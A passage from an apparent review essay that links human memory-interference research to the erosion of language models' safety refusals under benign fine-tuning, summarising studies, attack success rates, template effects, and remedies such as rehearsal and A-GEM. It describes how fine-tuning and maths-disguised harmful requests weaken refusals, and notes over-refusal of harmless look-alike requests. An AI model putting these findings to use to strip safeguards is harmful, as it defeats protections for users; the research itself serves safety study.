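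Holton and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of the two sets of plants. After Same or Near training, both sets occupied the same small set of dimensions. After Far training, the number of dimensions had doubled, and the new plants' representations were at right angles to the old ones, so the dot product between them was zero and there was no interference.

The averages for the Near participants combine two groups. On returning to task A, 38 of the 80 used the new rule and 42 went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the first group "lumpers" and the second "splitters". Lumpers lost less accuracy when the new plants first appeared (6 points against 21). They were also better at working out the winter position of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (81 per cent accuracy against 69). Splitters remembered individual summer positions better,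 and were more often right about which half of the study a plant had come from (90 per cent against 76). Splitters seem to have memorised plants, while lumpers learned a rule, which the second task overwrote.

Holton and colleagues found the same division in networks when they changed the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights formed compact representations shared between the tasks and always used the wrong rule at the retest. Networks with large starting weights kept the representations nearly separate and used the wrong rule with probability 0.20. Overlap therefore depends partly on the learner, so two models can forget different amounts after fine-tuning on identical data.

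The experiment also rules out the simplest form of the cue-overlap prediction, that a network forgets only when old and new inputs share features. Task B used new plants, and each plant was a separate input with nothing in common with any other, so x1·x2 was zero between old and new plants. A single-layer linear model would have shown no benefit, as Holton and colleagues point out, and no forgetting either. Their two-layer networks forgot completely because the second layer handled both sets of plants.

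This is a closer parallel to the loss of refusals than the A-B, A-C design because, as in benign fine-tuning, the later inputs are all new and the learner loses a general rule. However, Holton and colleagues used tiny networks and leave open whether deeper ones behave the same way. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) gave the plant task to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Networks with a separate module for each task developed an orderly arrangement, with shared representations for similar tasks and separate ones for dissimilar tasks, but a single undivided network did not. The separation that protected the Far networks may therefore depend on how a network is built.

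### Why a middling resemblance does the most damage

Across the three plant conditions, damage peaks at intermediate similarity. An identical rule does no damage, a slightly different one does a great deal, and an opposite one does little. This may be because the update equation multiplies overlap by conflict, and greater similarity between two tasks usually increases overlap but reduces conflict.

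Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, overlap equals similarity, and conflict equals 1 minus similarity. The product of overlap and conflict is then 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) at a similarity of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. Real tasks won't follow this curve exactly, but whenever one quantity rises from zero as the other falls to zero, their product is largest somewhere in between.

The theoretical paper *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* uses a linear model to separate the similarity of input features from the similarity of readouts, which turn those features into outputs. Similar features with dissimilar readouts are the worst combination both for keeping old learning and for speeding up new learning. Dissimilar features with similar readouts do relatively little harm. If this result applies to refusals, the harmless data that would damage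 them most would closely resemble harmful requests but require helpful answers. Developers who choose fine-tuning data only by overall similarity would miss this risk, because input similarity and response similarity have opposite effects.

### What rehearsal adds

The equation also implies a remedy, which researchers call rehearsal or replay. Once the score on the harmful request falls below 1, that request has an error, and training on it again from time to time corrects the error by pushing the score back up.

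In the two-feature example, training on both inputs together gives weights of −1/3 for "request format", 4/3 for "forgery" and −2/3 for "arithmetic". The maths problem scores −1 and the harmful request scores 1. The shared feature's weight still favours compliance, but the larger positive weight on "forgery" outweighs it. McCloskey and Cohen's network reached a similar solution when it learned both lists in alternation.

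In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and test standard remedies for it. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that only look harmful. They then fine-tuned it to solve school maths problems, classify film reviews as positive or negative, or write Python code. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three collections of harmful requests.

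| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Rehearsing stored refusals (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Removing conflicting updates (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Holding internal representations steady (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Restraining important weights (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

DER mixes old harmful requests into the fine-tuning data and penalises the model for departing from its earlier outputs. For maths, 250 stored examples, equal to 5 per cent of the new data, were enough, but DER reduced maths accuracy from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent.

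A-GEM applies the gradient form of the equation. Before each step, it takes the dot product of the loss gradient on the new data and the loss gradient on stored refusals. These gradients already include the errors, so the dot product combines conflict with overlap. If it is negative, the step would increase the loss on the stored refusals, so A-GEM subtracts the part of the step that would cause the increase.

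These tests used harmful requests from different collections than the ones the model rehearsed. In the toy example, rehearsal would help less with such requests. A second harmful request, with "poison" in place of "forgery", would recover only to 0.67, because rehearsal never includes its distinctive feature. The near-zero rates suggest that harmful requests have much more in common inside a real model than in the toy example.

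Developers don't always have the old training data, but a language model can generate text resembling it. *Forgetting in Language Models* proposes using this generated text instead. In a small demonstration, a model learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed, but it didn't fall when a frozen copy of the model supplied fresh examples of them before each new task. The method also worked when a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights was fine-tuned on a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced articles, stories and program code. A penalty for changing its predictions on this text removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

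None of those tests involved refusals. The generated text resembled pre-training documents, which contain few conversations where an assistant declines a request, so it is uncertain how well the method would preserve safety training. Replay also fails when a model has no spare capacity. A network with 6 million weights, trained on 100 billion words and word fragments, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

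The success of rehearsal is weak evidence for the cue-overlap prediction, because almost every account of forgetting predicts that rehearsal will help. Practice would restore a link that unlearning had weakened, strengthen a response that was losing a competition, or refresh a memory that had faded for no particular reason. Alssum and colleagues also did not measure overlap, so their results don't explain why the model lost ten times as many refusals after training on maths problems as it did after training on film reviews.

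If learning spreads through shared features, rehearsed refusals should also spread to harmless requests that look like harmful ones. In a side result from a version of their maths experiment where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 per cent of such requests, against 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF stores no refusals and only keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to what they were. It protected the model about as well as DER, but that model refused just 3.0 per cent of the harmless requests. The update equation predicts the extra refusals under DER, which a general benefit of practice would not predict by itself.

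## How much refusal does benign fine-tuning remove?

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model that Alssum and colleagues tested answered between 6 and 66 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the training data. Across other studies, the figures range from 0.1 to 85.7 per cent. An explanation of lost refusals has to account for both the loss and this spread, some of which comes from differences in how researchers train and test their models.

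### The first report

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for both models, and a collection of instructions about images for Llama only. To test the models, they assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

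After one epoch of fine-tuning on the benign Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 31.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the original model, which was tested with a different system prompt. Fine-tuning instead on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised the rate to 91.8 per cent. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data lowered the Alpaca rate only to about 20 per cent, and 1,000 refusals worked no better than 250.

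In both models, and after fine-tuning on each benign collection, refusals weakened most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have covered some categories less well than others, or that the bias goes back to pre-training. If overlap with the new data decided which refusals a model loses, different collections should damage different categories. But Alpaca and Dolly are both collections of everyday instructions, and that similarity alone might explain why they did similar damage.

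### From 0.1 to 85.7 per cent

Guo and colleagues used the same collection of harmful requests in 2026, with a newer judge, GPT-4o mini. Besides the models with 10,000 extra refusals, they tested models with 256 extra safety examples and models with none. The highest attack success rate, 85.7 per cent, came from a Llama 3.1 model with 256 extra examples, after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca. Without extra safety training, the same model reached 75.4 per cent. The 256 extra examples had brought the attack success rate to zero before fine-tuning, but afterwards the models with them were less safe than those with none, for both model families and both collections.

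Those runs used full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Many developers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, typically less than 1 per cent of the total. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on a Qwen 2.5 model with 256 extra safety examples, 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from zero to 0.1 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent under full fine-tuning.

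LoRA does not always protect a model. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model then answered 34 to 39 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the test collection. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, but found harmful replies to only 6.9 per cent of requests.

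The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply before and after fine-tuning. Each research team used its own judge, so small differences between teams mean little. "Rate" is the learning rate.

| Study | Model | New data | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | OpenAI's service, 1 pass | 1.8 | 31.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 256 extra safety examples | Alpaca, 100 examples | All weights, 5 passes, rate 0.00005 | 0 | 85.7 |
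| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, 100 examples | All weights, 5 passes, rate 0.00005 | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, 100 examples | LoRA, 5 passes, rate 0.0002 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5 passes, rate 0.0002 | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | LoRA | 7 | 34–39 |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | LoRA | 7 | 33–38 |
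| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | LoRA, up to 5 passes, rate 0.0002 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | School maths | LoRA, up to 5 passes, rate 0.0002 | 27.0 | 8.5 |

In the last row, fine-tuning on harmless data made a model safer. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, with no extra safety examples, once using full fine-tuning and once using LoRA. The training inputs overlapped equally with the harmful requests in both runs, but the model answered 75.4 per cent of those requests after full fine-tuning and 2.4 per cent after LoRA.

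Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. The result was 34.5 to 39.5 per cent, almost the same as for maths, although general instructions presumably have more in common with harmful requests than maths problems do.

### Learning rates, batches and passes

How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of passes through the data. The batch size is the number of examples the algorithm averages before each step, so smaller batches mean more steps and more erratic ones. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally removed more refusals. Extra passes did not always remove more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw harmful replies increase during the first one or two passes and then decrease, for reasons they could not identify. Two researchers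 who stopped at different points could therefore disagree about whether the same data had harmed the model.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five passes, which is only 25 steps. Those steps also lowered Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Few developers would keep such a model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is harder to dismiss, because the model still scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU while answering 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. However, the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA's advantage doesn't isolate the effect of partial updating.

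Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for much of the loss, rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and new skills. They fine-tuned Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and Orca while varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Better settings reduced unsafe replies from 16 to about 5 per cent, and the models remained as useful. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

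new average = β × previous average + (1 − β) × latest weights

When β is close to 1, the average moves slowly, so a single large step barely affects it. According to Kim and colleagues, this averaging protects refusals better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

However, Qi and colleagues measured these losses under standard settings. They followed the official recipe for fine-tuning Llama 2, and OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes through the training data. The two results are compatible if the standard settings are themselves poor for safety. Better settings would then prevent much of the loss, but developers who use the defaults would still see it.

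Kim and colleagues reduced the loss of refusal by changing the training settings, with the same data and without giving up usefulness. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cue-overlap prediction. In the linear example with one harmful request and one maths problem, training ends at the same weights whatever the learning rate, as long as the steps are small enough for it to settle, so a lower rate only delays the loss. In a large network, many different sets of weights can produce equally good answers to the new task, and some leave more refusals intact. The settings influence which set the training reaches.

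### What counts as losing a refusal

Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only replies that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. Kim and colleagues used keyword matching, which typically treats a reply as unsafe if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". If someone asks how to poison a neighbour and the model replies with a paragraph on why poisoning is a serious crime, keyword matching might count the reply as unsafe, while GPT-4 would probably give it a low score.

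Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared two judges on models they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. Llama Guard checked for harmful content, and the other judge checked for compliance with the request. All the models complied more often than they produced harmful content, so some of their answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, harmful content decreased between the first and fifth passes while compliance increased.

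Compliance is the better measure for the comparison with human memory, because a model that gives a harmless answer instead of a refusal has still failed to produce the old response. Vishnubhotla and colleagues obtained their low figures in the table with Llama Guard, so those figures may understate how many refusals the models lost.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 gave far fewer harmful replies than before on one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' four collections of requests, but more on another. Guo and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their models without extra safety training, which had an attack success rate of about 6 or 7 per cent on Qi and colleagues' requests but 55 per cent on StrongREJECT, a different collection. Training on 10,000 refusals lowered the StrongREJECT rate to 10 per cent, and 100 benign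 examples then raised it to 53 per cent. Measured on StrongREJECT, benign fine-tuning only undid the extra safety training, but measured on Qi and colleagues' requests, it left the model much less safe than it had been before that training.

### When a model can no longer answer

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should read safety scores together with measures of capability. Their clearest evidence comes from ARC, a set of school science questions answered with a single letter. Models trained on ARC also gave one-letter replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent in Qwen 3 4B and from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent in Qwen 3 8B. In a similar case, a model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a user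 who wanted help hiding the evidence of a murder.

A model can also look safe because its replies are useless. If a judge counts only replies that give practical help as successful attacks, the attack success rate falls as the model deteriorates and its replies become garbled. Qi and colleagues suggest that this may be why extra passes over the data did not always increase the harmfulness rate, because a model that overfits the new data may also become worse at answering harmful requests.

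In a word-pair experiment, a participant who writes nonsense beside MOSS has failed to recall NORTH, just like one who writes DAMP. By that standard, the one-letter replies count as forgetting, even though they are harmless. Attack success rate measures danger, so it can move in a different direction from the loss of refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking each model's replies for perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity often means the replies no longer make sense.

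Capability also matters when judging remedies. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes that LoRA makes to keep them in line with the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. With the safest version of SafeLoRA, Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to 2.5 per cent of requests after training on maths, but it hardly learned the new task. It solved 49.7 per cent of the maths problems, compared with 45.9 per cent before any fine-tuning and 68.5 per cent after ordinary LoRA. With another version, it solved 67.8 per cent and gave harmful replies to 3.2 per cent of requests, so in this case a model could keep its safety and still learn the maths.

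### Safety first or safety last

Developers usually add new skills after safety training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether this order affects forgetting. They took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and trained it on two tasks in turn, one for capability and one for safety, with 100 steps for each. The capability task was answering science or common-sense questions. The safety task was labelling statements as toxic or not, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, or responding gracefully to criticism of something offensive. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task after the model had learned the second.

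In all nine combinations, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task than when it was the capability task. Learning science questions after bias questions reduced accuracy on the bias questions by 43.5 percentage points. In the opposite order, accuracy on the science questions dropped by only 1.0 point.

Some of the asymmetry arises because accuracy on certain capability tasks started closer to guessing and had less room to fall. On one set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, the model's accuracy after the first stage was 61.1 per cent, about 11 points above guessing. It fell 9.3 points after the model learned to label toxic statements. In the reverse order, accuracy on toxic statements started about 41 points above guessing and fell 38.1 points. In both cases the model lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing. The science questions don't fit this explanation,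 since accuracy on them was far above guessing and hardly changed. Pre-training may already have taught the model most of the science it needed.

Cue overlap cannot produce an order effect by itself, because two tasks have the same features in common whichever comes first. Ung and colleagues propose a further factor, the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply errors on the first task increase as the weights move away from the values that training reached. At those values the loss is close to its minimum, so a small move barely raises it. For larger moves, there is an approximate upper limit:

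increase in the first task's loss ≤ ½ × (greatest curvature) × (distance the weights move)²

Doubling the distance the weights move quadruples the limit on forgetting. The curvature was much greater after the toxicity and bias tasks than after the capability tasks. Curvature accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting across the tasks, although six tasks are few for such an estimate. A higher learning rate on the second task also caused more forgetting, which is consistent with the formula if larger steps move the weights further.

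None of these tasks taught the model to refuse. The model forgot least, between 0.8 and 4.4 points, on responding to criticism, which was the task closest to an ordinary conversation. The order effect may therefore be smaller for refusals than the results for bias questions suggest.

### The amount of later learning

People also forget more when they learn more afterwards, even if the cues stay the same. Thune and Underwood found this by varying the number of trials on the second list. If they had given one group 20 trials with slightly similar cues and another group 2 trials with identical cues, the first group might have forgotten more, and it would have seemed that cue overlap doesn't increase forgetting.

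Comparing fine-tuning studies carries the same risk. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, increasing the Alpaca data from 100 to 5,000 examples raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate from 2.4 to 44.8 per cent, although the kind of input stayed the same. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 75.4 per cent after 100 examples and 71.2 per cent after 5,000. Melton and Irwin saw a similar levelling off in people who practised a second list heavily, but the model's general knowledge had nearly collapsed by 5,000 examples, so the 71.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

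Equal numbers of examples and steps are therefore not enough for a fair test of overlap. Unfamiliar tasks produce larger errors than tasks the model can nearly solve already, and larger errors move the weights further. Researchers who compare two sets of tasks should also check how far the weights moved and how well the model learned each task.

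## Are refusals kept when the context changes?

Bilodeau and Schlosberg's participants remembered a first list better when they learned the second list in a different room. In a language model, the prompt template is the closest thing to a room, since it surrounds every request whatever its subject. If templates work like rooms, a model fine-tuned under one template should lose refusals under that template and keep most of them under another. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, and their results are the best evidence for the cue-overlap prediction.

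### Five templates and one set of maths problems

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on the maths problems in GSM8K. They changed only the template, keeping the problems, answers, learning rate and number of passes the same. They repeated the training three times with each of five templates, then tested every model with all five.

Two of the templates are ordinary text. Plain text puts "Question:" before the request and "Answer:" after it. Alpaca text introduces the request as an instruction that describes a task. The other three add the markers that Meta's chat models expect around a user's turn. Plain chat wraps "Question:" and the request in these markers, and Alpaca chat wraps the Alpaca wording. Safety chat is plain chat preceded by Meta's safety prompt, a paragraph instructing the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid harmful or illegal content.

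The researchers compiled DirectHarm4, a set of 400 blunt requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose these subjects because fine-tuned models often stop refusing requests about them. As in Qi and colleagues' study, they counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest harmfulness score. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the three chat templates.

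| Template during fine-tuning | Tested in plain chat | Tested in Alpaca chat | Tested in safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain text | 7.8 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Alpaca text | 4.9 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Plain chat | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca chat | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Safety chat | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each column, the model trained with the test's template lost the most refusals. Training with the matching template lowered the refusal rate, relative to the untuned model, by 8 percentage points in plain chat, 42 in Alpaca chat and 18 in safety chat. Training with the other four templates lowered it by about 4, 10 and 0.6 points on average.

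Including the safety prompt during fine-tuning, as a cautious developer might, raised attack success under that prompt from 0 to 18.1 per cent. When the model was fine-tuned in plain chat and given the safety prompt only at the test, attack success was 1.1 per cent. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model goes into use. The model trained this way was only slightly worse at maths. Under the safety prompt, it solved 30.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 33.5 per cent for the model trained with the prompt and 6.5 per cent for the untuned model.

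The new skill therefore carried over to the safety prompt, but most of the damage to refusals did not. Cue overlap may explain the difference. A new maths problem resembles the training problems in content, so it still overlaps with them when the template changes. A request for a phishing email shares little with them except the template, so changing the template removes most of the overlap.

### The safety prompt's own effect

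A safety prompt also makes a model refuse more, apart from any effect of changing the context. It lowered the untuned model's attack success rate from 2.8 per cent in plain chat to zero. Comparing results across a row of the table therefore mixes the two effects. The model trained in plain chat answered 11.0 per cent of requests in plain chat and 1.1 per cent in safety chat, and some of that drop came from the safety prompt itself.

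Comparing models within a column avoids the problem, because they all took the same test. The models at 18.1 and 1.1 per cent were both tested with the safety prompt, so its presence at the test can't explain the difference. The Alpaca chat column shows a similar contrast without a safety prompt at the test. Training in Alpaca chat led to 46.4 per cent, while training in the other templates led to between 9.4 and 20.5 per cent.

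The safety-chat result has another possible explanation. The answer to a maths problem does not depend on a paragraph about harm, so a model that sees the paragraph before every problem may learn to disregard safety prompts in general. Two further templates help to test this. Self-Reminder puts an instruction to be responsible before and after the request, and In-context Defense opens with an example of a harmful request and a refusal. Models trained and tested with the same template answered 21.5 per cent of harmful requests under Self-Reminder and 27.6 per cent under In-context Defense. A model trained in plain chat answered 0.2 and 0.4 per cent when tested with these templates.

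When the researchers trained under one of the three safety templates and tested under another, attack success was in between, at 1.6 to 10.1 per cent. A model that had learned to disregard every safety prompt should have done as badly under a new prompt as under the one used in training. The highest rate came from training with Self-Reminder and testing with Meta's safety prompt, which both warn against harmful content in similar words. This pattern fits the cue-overlap prediction, although Lyu and colleagues did not measure how similar the templates were. A model could also learn to disregard only the kind of prompt it had seen, which is hard to distinguish from cue overlap.

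A smaller amount of new learning is a less likely explanation. Lyu and colleagues also tested Llama 2-Chat at several points during training. When the training and test templates matched, attack success generally rose with maths accuracy. When the model was trained in plain chat and tested with the safety prompt, attack success stayed low throughout, even after its maths had improved.

### When a different template did not protect refusals

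The tests in text format produced several exceptions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat answered 11.8 per cent of harmful requests in plain text. Fine-tuning in plain text raised this to 40.1 per cent, and fine-tuning in plain chat raised it almost as much, to 34.1 per cent. Fine-tuning raised it only to 17.2 per cent in Alpaca text and 19.3 per cent in Alpaca chat.

Cue overlap can account for these figures, since plain text and plain chat both put "Question:" before the request and the two Alpaca templates use different wording. But shared wording does not predict the results in Alpaca chat. Training in Alpaca text, which has almost the same words as Alpaca chat, led to an attack success rate of 11.0 per cent in Alpaca chat. Training in plain chat, which shares little with Alpaca chat except the markers, led to 20.5 per cent. Using wording to explain the earlier figures and markers to explain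 these would mean choosing the measure of overlap after seeing the results.

Another exception is harder to explain. When Lyu and colleagues trained the model with the safety prompt and tested it with the Alpaca template, it answered 63.0 per cent of the requests. It answered fewer, 57.5 per cent, after training with the Alpaca template itself, even though the two templates share very little text.

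The damage also depends on which template the developer trains on. Training in plain chat added 22 points to the attack success rate in plain text, but training in plain text added only 5 points in plain chat. Shared features alone don't explain this difference, because the overlap between two templates is the same in both directions. Refusals may be stronger in chat format, where the untuned model already refused more often. In the toy model, the same drop in score can push a weak refusal below the threshold and leave a strong one above it, so attack success rates measure the underlying loss poorly.

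### Other models and other training data

Lyu and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Mistral 7B Instruct. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on general instructions from OpenOrca. Leaving the safety prompt out of training helped in all three cases. The figures below are attack success rates on DirectHarm4, in per cent, with the safety prompt present during testing.

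| Model and data | Untuned | Trained with the safety prompt | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 0.8 | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 4.5 | 48.0 | 5.8–19.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.8 | 21.5 | 0.8–2.5 |

Tests without a safety prompt gave less consistent results. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested in plain chat, training in the same template lowered attack success from 27.3 to 22.8 per cent, while training with the safety prompt raised it to 36.3 per cent, the opposite of what cue overlap predicts. Mistral answered 72 to 77 per cent of the requests in plain chat, whichever template it had trained in. It had refused only half of them before fine-tuning, so it had fewer refusals to lose. After training on OpenOrca, Llama 2-Chat answered 42.5 to 45.8 per cent of the requests in Alpaca chat, whichever of the three tested templates it had trained in.

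There is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning without a safety prompt leaves much of that prompt's protection in place. The broader claim that any change of template protects refusals fits Llama 2-Chat on maths problems fairly well, but fits the other cases poorly. Refusals that return once the fine-tuning context is gone also resemble what psychologists call renewal, which does not depend on competition between responses in the same way as retroactive interference.

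All three models date from 2023. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reversed the arrangement with a newer model. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model that reasons before it answers, to refuse harmful requests while a safety prompt was present, then tested it without the prompt. The model became safer even without the prompt, so at least some of what it had learned with the prompt carried over. But Latif and colleagues were adding refusals, so their experiment doesn't show whether a newer model would keep its existing ones in Lyu and colleagues' design.

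### Harmful requests that look like maths problems

Overlap can also come from the request itself. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 requests, called GSM-Danger. Each begins like a school maths problem and ends by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. In one, a boy works out how many packs of beer to buy for a party and then wants to invite his friends to a drunk-driving competition. Llama 2-Chat answered at most 4 per cent of these requests before fine-tuning on maths.

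After fine-tuning, with the same template in training and test, the model answered 22 per cent of the prompts in plain chat, 41 per cent in Alpaca chat and 38 per cent with the safety prompt. The increase over the rate before fine-tuning was more than twice as large as on DirectHarm4 in plain chat and with the safety prompt, but slightly smaller in Alpaca chat. Greater overlap in content therefore went with greater loss of refusals in two of the three comparisons.

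The contrast became clearer when the researchers mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies into the maths data. When fine-tuning and testing used the same template, attack success fell to 2.5 per cent or less on DirectHarm4 but stayed between 12 and 14 per cent on GSM-Danger. The added requests were mostly single blunt sentences, much like those in DirectHarm4. The GSM-Danger requests were less like the added ones and more like the maths problems, so cue overlap predicts both results.

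The comparison has a weakness as an A-B, A-C test, because GSM-Danger requests differ from DirectHarm4 requests in more than their resemblance to maths problems. They are also longer, reach the harmful part indirectly, and all ask for the same kind of post. A better control would put the same request in an equally long story without arithmetic.

### Safety examples chosen for similarity

An experimenter can also change the first list and keep the second the same. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by choosing which examples taught a model to refuse. Meta does not publish its safety training data, so they built their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2. They trained each model on 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of safe responses to harmful prompts, drawn from a pool of 7,774.

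To select the safety examples, they ran each one through a chat model that had received no safety training and recorded its internal representation at the last word or word fragment of the response. They did the same for every example in the later fine-tuning task. The similarity of two examples with representations a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a·b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

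A value of 1 means that the representations point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The numerator is the dot product from the update equation, but dividing by the lengths removes the effect of size. For each safety example, the researchers averaged its similarity to all the examples in the later task. They then trained separate models on the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones and a random selection.

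Finally, they fine-tuned every model on one of two benign datasets, Alpaca or SAMSum, which consists of chat conversations with summaries. An automatic judge checked the models' replies to a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge labeled unsafe.

| Model | Safety examples | Later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
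| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Refusals taught with dissimilar examples lasted better in every row. The researchers also trained two Gemma 2 models from Google and a small Qwen 3 model from Alibaba. Across all five models, the least similar examples preserved refusals better than the most similar ones in all 18 comparisons on benign tasks without added defences. This consistency is unlikely to be luck, though most of the differences are only a few points.

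If loss rises steadily with similarity, a random selection should fall between the two extremes. It did in all nine comparisons on SAMSum but in only three of the nine on Alpaca. In the other six, the random selection was the worst of the three.

The reduction of up to 10.33 points reported in the abstract matches the gap for the 13B model on SAMSum. Part of that gap existed before the later task began, when the 13B models taught with similar examples gave unsafe replies to 16.7 per cent of requests on average, and those taught with dissimilar examples to 10.3 per cent. The 7B models give clearer evidence because their unsafe reply rates were almost equal before the later task.

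The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. In the 7B model, using 5,000 random examples instead of 1,000 reduced unsafe replies by 15 percentage points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and by 12 after SAMSum. Using the whole pool reduced them further, to 32.3 and 29.7 per cent. These rates were lower than with the 5,000 least similar examples alone, so including the more similar examples still helped.

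The design has a clear advantage over comparisons between fine-tuning datasets because, within each row, every model learned the same new material with the same settings, so the tasks did not differ in difficulty or length. But the experiment tests a slightly different claim from the cue-overlap prediction, because the models differed in where their refusals came from, while the new inputs and test requests stayed the same. The result supports the prediction only if refusals learned from dissimilar examples depend on different features of a request, which later training is less likely to alter.

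Two other differences could have contributed. Hsiung and colleagues took each representation at the end of the response, so their measure combines input similarity with response similarity, which Osgood plotted on separate axes. The similarity scores of the least similar examples also varied more. If those examples covered a wider range of harmful requests, the model may have learned to refuse more broadly.

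### Benign data that resembles harmful data

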